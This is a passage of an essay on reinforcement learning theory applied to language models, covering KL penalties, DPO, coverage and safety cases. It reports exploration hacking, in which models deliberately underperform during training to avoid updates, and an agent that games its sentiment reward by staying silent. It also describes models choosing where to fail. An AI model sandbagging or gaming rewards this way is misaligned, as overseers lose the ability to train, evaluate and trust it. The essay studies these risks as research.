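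The theory's assumptions about the environment fit language models better than they fit robots. When a robot pushes a crate, it can't be sure where the crate will end up, and much of the proof that Q-learning converges deals with this kind of noise. When a language model adds a token, the next state is just the old text plus that token. The possible texts form a tree rooted at the prompt, with only one path to each text. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) point out in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that these known transitions make the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a prompt, makes one choice (the whole response) and receives a reward. Results about single-state environments then apply directly. A learner can also return to any point in a text and try another continuation, which a robot can't do after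 breaking a vase.

The tree stops being predictable once the model uses tools. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds tokens predictably until it finishes a message, then receives a reply from a user or program that it could not have foreseen. The agent also cannot take back an email once it has been sent.

### The best policy under a penalty

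The earlier example of an overrated response used a formula, without proof, for the best policy under a penalty for leaving the reference policy. Most papers on language models write the strength of that penalty as $\beta$ instead of $\lambda$. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short derivation of the best policy. Define

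$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the reference policy cancels and leaves

$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

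The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of one in a million, and a flawed reward function scores it 1 higher than every other response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the response's odds by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the probability is 99.8%. The probability jumps because making the response certain incurs a penalty of $\beta \times \log(1{,}000{,}000)$, or $13.8\beta$. This penalty is 1.38 in the first case, more than the reward gain of 1, but only 0.69 in the second.

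Training can have the same effect as halving $\beta$ without anyone deciding to change it. Oh and colleagues note that some training proceeds in rounds, with the policy from one round used as the reference policy for the next. By the formula, two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ lead to the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.05$. The probability of the bad response reaches 2% after the first round and 99.8% after the second.

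The derivation assumes that the policy can give every response its own probability, like a table with one row per response, and that training reaches the optimum. A real run stops early and raises the probability only of responses it has sampled, or ones like them. The formula therefore describes only the optimal policy, a limitation that Turner came to regret in his own theorems. A response with a probability of one in a million may never appear in training, in which case it stays rare whatever $\beta$ is.

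### Running the formula backwards

Rafailov and colleagues turned this optimality result into a training method, direct preference optimization or DPO. Their data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

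The expression for $r(y)$ above contains $\beta \log Z$, and nobody can compute $Z$ because it is a sum over every possible response. But both answers share the same prompt and so the same $Z$, which cancels in the subtraction:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

Everything on the right is now a probability that a network can compute. DPO adjusts the network until this expression fits the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or sampling during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

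The algebra applies unchanged to neural networks, unlike the proof behind Double Q-learning. But the algebra describes only what the network would learn from enough comparisons if it were flexible enough and people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model.

DPO also gives a sense of how loose a typical penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues use a default $\beta$ of 0.1. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a reward difference of 1 means people prefer the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. At the optimum, a 73% preference would multiply the relative odds of the two answers by 22,000, and an 88% preference by 485 million.

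Oh and colleagues apply the same idea to each token of an agent's work. They prove that, for a policy that is optimal under the penalty,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where both values include the cost of future penalties. The right-hand side is the advantage of token $a$. In pure text, adding these advantages over a whole answer gives its total reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

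When an agent uses tools, the sum of the log-ratios no longer recovers the reward. Suppose an agent runs a search that finds the right page half the time, earning a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The agent chose the same tokens in both cases, so the log-ratios are the same. But the equation for each token still holds, so the log-ratios reflect the agent's choice rather than its luck, which is often what an evaluator wants.

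To test this, Oh and colleagues took published models from before and after reinforcement learning and used the log-ratios to score agents' attempts at tasks. Picking the best of eight attempts by these scores worked better than using reward models trained for the purpose. However, they tried several ways of combining the token scores and used the best one for each task, which biases the comparison in favor of the log-ratios. The published models also had not reached an exact optimum, so the experiment supports the claim that the log-ratio is a useful signal but does not confirm the equation.

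### When the reference policy is an imitation

In the formula, a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero. Engineers who rely on the penalty for safety hope for nearly the same result. If the people whose text trained the model would never do a terrible thing, the reference policy should give it a negligible probability, and the penalty should keep that probability negligible. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this hope fails when the reference policy only imitates people.

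The argument starts from the fact that two small KL divergences, one between each policy and a shared imitator, don't guarantee a small divergence between the policies themselves. Suppose a trustworthy assistant never forwards private emails. Examples of her behavior can't establish this with certainty, so a model trained to imitate her forwards one in a hundred. By the usual measure it is a good imitation, with a divergence of only 0.01. If an agent is then trained with a penalty for diverging from the imitator, and it also forwards one in a hundred, its divergence from the imitator is zero and it receives no penalty, but its divergence from the assistant is infinite.

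The main theorem is about an idealised imitator that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the behaviour it has seen. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can run. Cohen and colleagues then consider the first time that some simple event occurs, such as the first message of more than a million characters.

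For every program in the imitator's collection, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event and pursues reward afterwards. The twin needs extra code to recognise the event, represent the reward and search for a good plan. If this code is $\Delta$ bits long, the twin starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Earlier data can't lower that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until the event. When the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives at least that much weight to the pursuit of reward, and an agent can switch to pursuing reward with a total divergence of about $\Delta$ bits.

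The penalty applies only once, however long the agent runs. Suppose the extra code takes 1,000 bits, or about 693 in the natural-logarithm units used so far. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 69, and an agent that gains one extra unit of reward per step makes up for it in 70 steps. More training data hardly helps. With more data, more of the simplest events have already occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

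The theorem shows that a dangerous policy can fit within a modest divergence budget. It does not show that training would find that policy, and a real network is not a Solomonoff inductor. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. Mixtral was also the reference policy. An ordinary penalty on each token was hard to tune because the agent either ignored it or learned nothing, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation.

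With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty messages lead to more empty messages, so the teacher kept earning half-points. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more turns into the transcript. With a budget of 10, it used the same strategy less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred untrained Mixtral's conversations to the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time.

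As in the proof, the agent used much of its budget in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none. Cohen and colleagues note that a budget of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent after a student had just said, "I didn't want to bother you."

A simpler explanation for why silence uses so little of the budget is that base models tend to continue whatever pattern a transcript contains. The agent still uses budget once for a lasting benefit, but this explanation doesn't require the careful open-mindedness that the theorem relies on. The experiment also didn't test the claim that reward-seeking plans are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons. It was small, with three runs at the larger budget and four at the smaller, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent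 had learned too little. I think it is good evidence that a total budget that looks tight can permit a large change in behaviour, but weak evidence for the worst case.

Other measures of distance don't fix the problem. Comparing visit counts, as Laidlaw's group did, would still measure distance from the imitator. Total variation distance, which adds up the changes in probability, is worse because a limit of 0.1 could let an agent do something 10% of the time that even a perfect reference policy never does.

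Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation assigns. If one explanation gives forwarding the email a probability of 2% and another gives it zero, the imitator uses zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true explanation is in the set, staying close to this imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the people themselves. However, nobody knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

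### Good answers the model can't find

Now suppose that the response at one in a million is a correct proof of a hard theorem. The formula still puts it at 99.8% when $\beta$ is 0.05, but training has to find it first. Foster and colleagues measure this difficulty with the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

which is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference policy before a good one appears by luck. In this example it is about a million.

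Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses someone has to score from the number the model has to generate. A learner that just samples from its current policy and scores the results needs at least about $C$ of both. A learner that chooses which responses to score can need far fewer scores. If the reward depends on 50 known features of a response, for example, a modest number of well-chosen responses is enough to learn how much each feature counts, even if none of those responses is any good. The learner still has to generate a good response, however, and Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that can reach responses only by sampling the model needs about $C$ samples in the worst case. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, roughly achieves this limit while using few scores.

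Long answers do very badly by this measure. If each of ten tokens in the right answer has a reference probability of one in ten, the whole answer has a probability of one in ten billion. But text has a tree structure, so a learner can return to a promising beginning and explore from there. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions about what the learner can represent, the work required then depends on coverage of single tokens, which is only about ten in this example. In this respect, text suits exact theory better than most physical tasks do. The proofs cover only a simple kind of policy with fixed features, although Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuning a large network behaves similarly.

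Which pretrained models have good coverage? Engineers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average number of bits by which the model is surprised by real text. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show why that average can mislead. They define the coverage profile of a model $\hat\pi$ as

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

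where $\pi$ is the distribution that the training text came from. This is the share of that text which the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so a low value is good.

Suppose that the text contains only good answers and that two models have the same average surprise on it. Model A gives a good answer with probability 1/2 on half of the prompts and 1/10,000 on the rest. Model B gives a good answer with probability about 1/140 on every prompt. If each model writes 1,000 answers per prompt and keeps the best, B almost always succeeds, while A fails on nearly half of the prompts.

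Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for this best-of-$N$ method to work. They also prove that training on next-token prediction improves coverage as a by-product, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy. In a small experiment on graph reasoning, coverage sometimes got worse late in training while cross-entropy kept improving, so the model with the best cross-entropy was not always the best one to sample from.

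Chen and colleagues describe the role of coverage in reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, as "less well understood". They do cite earlier studies in which a model's best-of-$N$ performance strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning. If the connection holds, engineers could use best-of-$N$ performance to judge whether a particular model is ready to learn a particular task, which they could not do with the convergence theorems.

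Poor coverage limits what the model can learn, but it also protects against rare bad responses, which are as hard to find as rare good ones. I would not rely on this protection for long. Researchers have reason to improve exploration because it helps find proofs and programs, but an algorithm that finds rare answers with high rewards will also find the ones that a flawed reward overrates.

### Models that withhold their best answers

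The convergence theorems assume that the designer controls exploration. A Q-learner's code makes it take random actions some of the time, regardless of the values in its table. A language model has no separate exploration rule. The policy being trained generates the attempts it learns from, so if it avoids certain answers, they stay out of its training data.

Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids certain actions during training to influence what it will become. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this could cause harm even if every policy that maximises the reward is safe. Its example is debate, a training scheme in which two models argue before a judge. The best policy for a debater is to expose the flaws in its opponent's case. But if a debater never mentions a flaw it notices,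 training cannot reward it for doing so, and the judge reaches the wrong conclusion.

Suppose a model could solve 60% of a set of problems but holds back, so that it succeeds only once in a million attempts. If GRPO compares eight attempts, all eight will almost certainly fail, and the reward will not change the model, just as when a model can't find the answer. DQN failed at *Montezuma's Revenge* because it never found the rewards, whereas this model is able to earn them but avoids doing so. An engineer couldn't distinguish the two cases from the rewards alone.

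The clearest cases so far are models that researchers trained to underperform on chosen tasks. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) did this with 14-billion-parameter models in *Exploration Hacking*. Some kept underperforming on those tasks through reinforcement learning that rewarded success, while learning normally on others. Models that were only told to underperform mostly recovered their abilities during training.

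Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that nobody had trained to resist. When the prompt included only the fact that they were in training, most answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons, and they rarely underperformed to avoid updates. Given more information about the training and its consequences, some reasoned explicitly about avoiding updates and did worse on the task. This was somewhat more common when they found the information in files than when it was in the prompt. In the test with files, it happened in about 18% of trials even with the least information. Many models reasoned about their training without deliberately underperforming.

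Another language model could also usually pick out the specially trained models by reading their answers, and brief supervised training on good examples restored the hidden ability. But these models reasoned openly about what they were doing, and all came from one model family, so a model that revealed less might be harder to detect.

Standard reinforcement learning tools offer limited help against exploration hacking. UK AISI lists as open questions whether a penalty for leaving the reference policy, or a bonus for varied answers, could prevent it. If the reference policy already withholds its best answers, the penalty preserves the problem. The bonus has the same weakness as any random search through text, since most varied answers are wrong. Supervised examples work because they supply the missing answers directly, but there would be none for a task that no person or trusted model can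 do. In one test by Jang and colleagues, the examples came from a smaller model, which suggests that their source need not be as capable as the model being trained.

### Is reinforcement learning theory out of date?

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse defends his field against people who ask why anyone still studies reinforcement learning now that language models exist. His main argument relies on the same limit on examples. He concedes that reward is not essential to current models, and that supervised training or prompting can give similar results, but he argues that every other method is limited by what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their strengths, but it needs something like a reward to invent new strategies and become far better than those players.

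Turner later came to think, however, that AI took a different path from the one his theory predicted, because language models learn human concepts from text before they receive any reward.

Later developments have supported Skalse's view that reward is important. If anything, he conceded too much, since by 2026 Jang and colleagues were describing reinforcement learning as essential to how developers train language models to reason and act as agents. Theorems about what happens when a reward is slightly wrong therefore concern a method that developers use on a large scale.

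The coverage results qualify his argument about chess, though. A chess program can play millions of games, each taking little compute, and has only a few dozen legal moves per turn. A language model has to find new ideas among an astronomical number of texts by sampling from a distribution it learned from people. Reward can take it beyond what any person knows how to do, but probably by steps that are already reasonably likely under the pretrained model. This still limits what it can learn, though less than imitation would.

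Turner is right about a different question, which is what reward acts on. His power-seeking theorems count reward functions as if nothing else shaped the agent. The formula for the penalised optimum contains both influences:

$$\log\pi^*(y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

The first term comes from pretraining and the second from reward. For the response whose probability is one in a million, the first term is −13.8. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the second term is 10, so pretraining mostly determines the outcome and the response stays rare. When $\beta$ is 0.05, the second term is 20, and reward determines the outcome.

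A theory must account for the pretrained model to be right about the first case, and for reward to be right about the second. Longer training and repeated rounds move a model from the first case towards the second, provided it ever samples the answers the reward favours.

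## Deciding whether a toy theorem is worth proving

A theorem can be true and relevant and still not be worth proving, because the person who proves it could have done something else. Vanessa Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* asked donors to fund a third researcher for a two-person group working on the theory of learning agents. The group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. The request raised nothing. At that rate of spending, a theorem that takes one person two years costs about $400,000 and displaces whatever else that person would have found out.

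### Why experiments may not be enough

Joar Skalse doubts that experiments alone can give acceptable assurance for very powerful AI systems. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, he asks for quantitative guarantees that rest on explicit assumptions others can inspect. He thinks a mature science of networks' internal workings could also supply such guarantees, but that the field is not progressing fast enough.

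If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Even this limit applies only to situations like those tested. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) adds that without a theory, it is hard to know how results extend to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms. A proof still leaves doubt about its assumptions, but people can examine those. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

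Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of agents, and she starts with simple learners because of what existing theory covers. At one extreme is AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable world, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. At the other extreme are MDPs with few states, which efficient algorithms can learn. But a world of twenty objects, each in one of ten conditions, has 10²⁰ states, too many for those algorithms. Kosoy is looking for a class of worlds in between, with enough structure for a real computer to learn and enough variety to describe reality. She uses small MDPs as a starting point for that search, not as models of future AI systems.

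Small worlds can also show that a hoped-for theorem is false before anyone spends years on it. For example, an agent can't always learn a world quickly, even if the world has a short description and none of the agent's mistakes is permanent. Kosoy's counterexample is a computer terminal with a password. A 20-digit binary password adds only 20 bits to the description, but an agent that tries one password after another needs about half a million attempts on average.

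Progress towards the middle has been slow. *Dimensional regret without resets* bounds an agent's regret, the reward it loses because it has to learn, using measures of how hard the world is to learn instead of the number of states. The bound still assumes a world without traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never undo. In infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's main framework for agents that cannot represent the true world exactly, an agent uses sets of probabilities instead of single ones and plans for the worst case. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory* reviews what researchers can prove about such agents in general and finds the guarantees "pretty weak".

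### A proof as one part of a safety case

The alignment team at UK AISI has a more limited use for theory. It wants to use asymptotic guarantees to help build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that a system will meet some specification if its training process gets enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. The team thinks that tests on current models may be too weak to support a safety case and that formally verifying a whole network may be too hard.

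Its main example is again debate between two models, for which a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the models to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the models play it well.
3. The models will behave similarly once in use.
4. Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A theorem about the game supports the second claim, but no such theorem can rule out exploration hacking, which threatens the first. Even the second claim is unproven for debate in general, because a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument with a flaw that would take an honest opponent exponentially longer to find.

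The fourth claim is harder to establish than it looks, because learning theory usually guarantees success in all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and a model answers a million questions, it may get 1,000 wrong. Randomly scattered errors might do little harm, but UK AISI points out that a capable model might choose where to fail, and the theorem would still hold if it failed on the 1,000 questions that matter most.

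### What else a theorist could do

Short timelines are the simplest argument against long theoretical programmes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked for years on mathematical foundations for safe AI, moved to policy and public outreach because its leaders no longer expected to finish in time. Kosoy told Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that she expects dangerous AI to be several decades away. She also argues that if governments delay it, theory is the best use of the extra time.

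Her second argument is weaker if the delay is short, because a theory that takes ten years to develop can't help with a system that arrives in three. But this objection applies to long research programmes, and some useful theorems can be proved quickly. For example, the derivation behind direct preference optimization takes only a few lines.

Alexander Turner moved from theory to experiments at the end of 2022. He later gave three reasons: AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, he was tired of arguing with people online, and a fellow researcher, Andrew Critch, had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. Critch advised him to do something that other people don't know how to do, and to explain the theory when they ask how. Only the first reason is about the value of theory. The third is a claim about persuasion, and Turner's career gives evidence for and against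 it, since his power-seeking proofs also attracted an audience.

Researchers may also choose problems because they can solve them. Critics say theorists spent years on tabular learners largely because theorems about tables are easier to prove. Skalse counts his agenda's tractability so far in its favour, and in early 2025 he thought one to three years might be enough for a mathematical theory of how to specify goals. But a problem can be tractable because its assumptions have removed whatever made it important. He guards against this by working on one of the hardest questions he could find, which is whether the goals we infer from people's behaviour will be only slightly wrong if our model of how they behave is slightly wrong.

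UK AISI warns that researchers are drawn to empirically convenient problems as well as theoretically appealing ones. For example, tasks that people can easily check may also be unusually easy for safety methods, and so hide how those methods fail.

### Theory about networks themselves

A mathematician who accepts all these objections could still work on the theory of deep learning. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions, and that a useful replacement will probably build on singular learning theory.

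Classical statistics usually assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives a different function, but in a neural network many settings give the same function. Suppose a model has two parameters between 0 and 1 and its error is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Only one setting is exactly right, and about 0.008% of settings have an error below 0.0001. If the error is $w_1^2 w_2^2$ instead, every setting with either parameter at 0 is exactly right, and 5.6% have an error below 0.0001. A learner that chose settings at random would get an error below 0.0001 about 700 times as often in the second model.

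Singular learning theory describes this difference with a number $\lambda$, which is lower when more settings work nearly as well as the best. Given $n$ training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the kind of solution for which

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

is smallest, where $L$ is the average error on an example. Suppose a crude solution has $L = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 1$, and a more complex one has $L = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 5$. With 1,000 examples the totals are 27 and 45, so the learner prefers the crude solution. With 10,000 they are 209 and 146, so it switches. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes in which error falls and complexity rises. Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob tested predictions about $\lambda$ on a small network trained to do clock arithmetic, and several held closely.

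This is also a toy example, but the toy is a neural network, so the researchers did not have to assume away shared parameters. So far the theory barely covers reinforcement learning, in which the data change as the policy improves. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* lists extending it to that setting among its open problems. Kosoy gives deep learning theory a low priority for two other reasons: many academics already work on it, and a breakthrough might help companies build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to make them safe. The first is a good argument about where one more researcher would help most. The second also applies to parts of her own agenda, as she acknowledges.

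### Questions to ask before starting

These disagreements suggest some questions that a theorist could answer in an afternoon, before spending two years on a proof.

One question is which false assumption the proof depends on. Every toy theorem has false assumptions, but many of them aren't needed for the result. Skalse's results about hackable rewards, for example, hold for any learning rule. But the 2021 power-seeking theorem needs an agent that has fully optimised its reward. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training never quite produces such an agent, because networks can't represent every policy, data are limited, and training stops before it finds the best parameters. The question is inferred from cases like these.

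It also matters whether the conclusion weakens gradually or vanishes when that assumption is relaxed. Skalse asks this about methods that learn rewards, since their assumptions about human psychology will never be exactly right. *Entropic Regret I* proves a bound for worlds without randomness and predicts a somewhat weaker one for random worlds, which would be a gradual loss. But a bound that assumes there are no traps gives no protection against irreversible mistakes, which are the ones safety researchers most want to prevent. Suppose an agent must make a permanent choice between left and right, where one gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other gives nothing. If the agent can't tell which is which, there is some world in which it loses at least half the reward on average, however long it runs.

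A third question, also an inference, is what result in a trained model would count against the theorem's relevance. The power-seeking theorems do badly on this because no single model's behaviour could contradict them. The prediction that a neutral agent won't give anything up to delay its shutdown does better, because researchers could test it and found it only partly true.

Finally, a theorist can ask who would act differently if the theorem were true. UK AISI builds a version of this question into its method by first sketching a safety case, then looking for gaps in it and seeking researchers who could fill them. This test is too strict for some basic research, because nobody can name in advance everyone who will use a new concept. A theorist who can't name anyone should at least be able to say what the next theorem would be.

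### Trying the questions on a theorem about forgetting

Developers often fine-tune a model again after training it to refuse harmful requests. UK AISI asks how fast this later fine-tuning erodes the safety training and whether theorists can prove an upper limit on the rate.

A tabular learner stores a separate entry for each prompt, so fine-tuning it on new prompts leaves the old entries unchanged and it forgets nothing. The proof depends entirely on this separation, so the theorem is worthless for a neural network, which shares parameters across prompts.

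The smallest useful model must share parameters between prompts. Let a prompt be a list of features $x$, scaled to have length 1, and let the model's score for it be $w \cdot x$, where 1 means refuse and 0 means comply. The model starts with $w = x_h$, where $x_h$ is a harmful prompt, so it gives that prompt a score of 1. A developer then trains it to comply with harmless prompts $x_1$ to $x_m$, which overlap with the harmful prompt but not with each other. Write $c_i = x_h \cdot x_i$ for each overlap. The model's score for $x_i$ starts at $c_i$, and gradient training brings it to 0 by subtracting $c_i x_i$ from $w$. The score for the harmful prompt falls to

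$$1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i^2$$

| Harmless prompts | Overlap of each | Final score for the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 0 (a table) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 |

The tabular conclusion weakens gradually as the overlap grows, but small overlaps add up, so a hundred harmless prompts that are each only slightly similar to the harmful one can erase the refusal.

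The proof now depends on features staying fixed, but fine-tuning a real network also changes how it represents prompts. A short training run may change these representations only slightly, so the formula is most likely to hold there. Engineers could measure the overlaps in a network's internal activity, fine-tune it, and check whether refusals decline as the formula predicts. The formula would be a poor guide if the network stopped refusing when the sum was near 0 or kept refusing when the sum was near 1.

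A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could use the result to screen their data before training. It could also test the finished model on harmful prompts, which takes little effort and needs no theorem. The theorem would be most useful for prompts that nobody thought to test. The toy version is worth proving because its proof takes only a few lines. A proof for realistic networks might take years, so a theorist should wait for the experiment's results before starting one.

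### When machines write the proofs

AI systems may soon change how much work a proof takes. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such formal proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). One expert spending a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to check them all.

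Experiments may also come to take less work, and Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) have studied automating them in alignment research. If machines can supply both proofs and experiments, the bottleneck may be choosing definitions and assumptions. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions as written, but not that "power" or "interruption" in the theorem means what people care about.

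Past mistakes mostly fit this claim. A computer could have checked every theorem in Turner's thesis without finding the mistake about reward that he came to regret. It could also have verified the theorem about interruptible agents without revealing how much depends on how engineers log a stop button. The theorem about unhackable rewards for finite sets of policies is an exception, because a formal proof would have exposed its missing condition.

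The claim is less convincing if it means that definitions will stay as hard to produce as they are now. Laidlaw and his colleagues, for example, arrived at the effective horizon after noticing a pattern in their data. Machines that make experiments easy to run could find more such patterns and search for cases where a proposed definition gives absurd results. Someone still has to decide which results are absurd. Skalse and his colleagues could not have learned from a proof that their definition of hackability was too strict.

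Letting an AI system judge whether a toy theorem is worth proving is also risky. UK AISI notes that an automated researcher could be honest and still be wrong. Evidence about future systems will also stay scarce, because nobody can experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet. Kosoy wants a theory in order to know how far the results of experiments on today's models extend, and that reason still applies when the experiments are easy to run.

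Faster proofs change how theorists choose assumptions. When a proof takes two years, a theorist has to choose one set of assumptions and hope it is a good one. If a proof took a day, the theorist could relax the assumptions one at a time and see which of them the conclusion depends on. The main limit would then be the time engineers have to read and test the resulting theorems.
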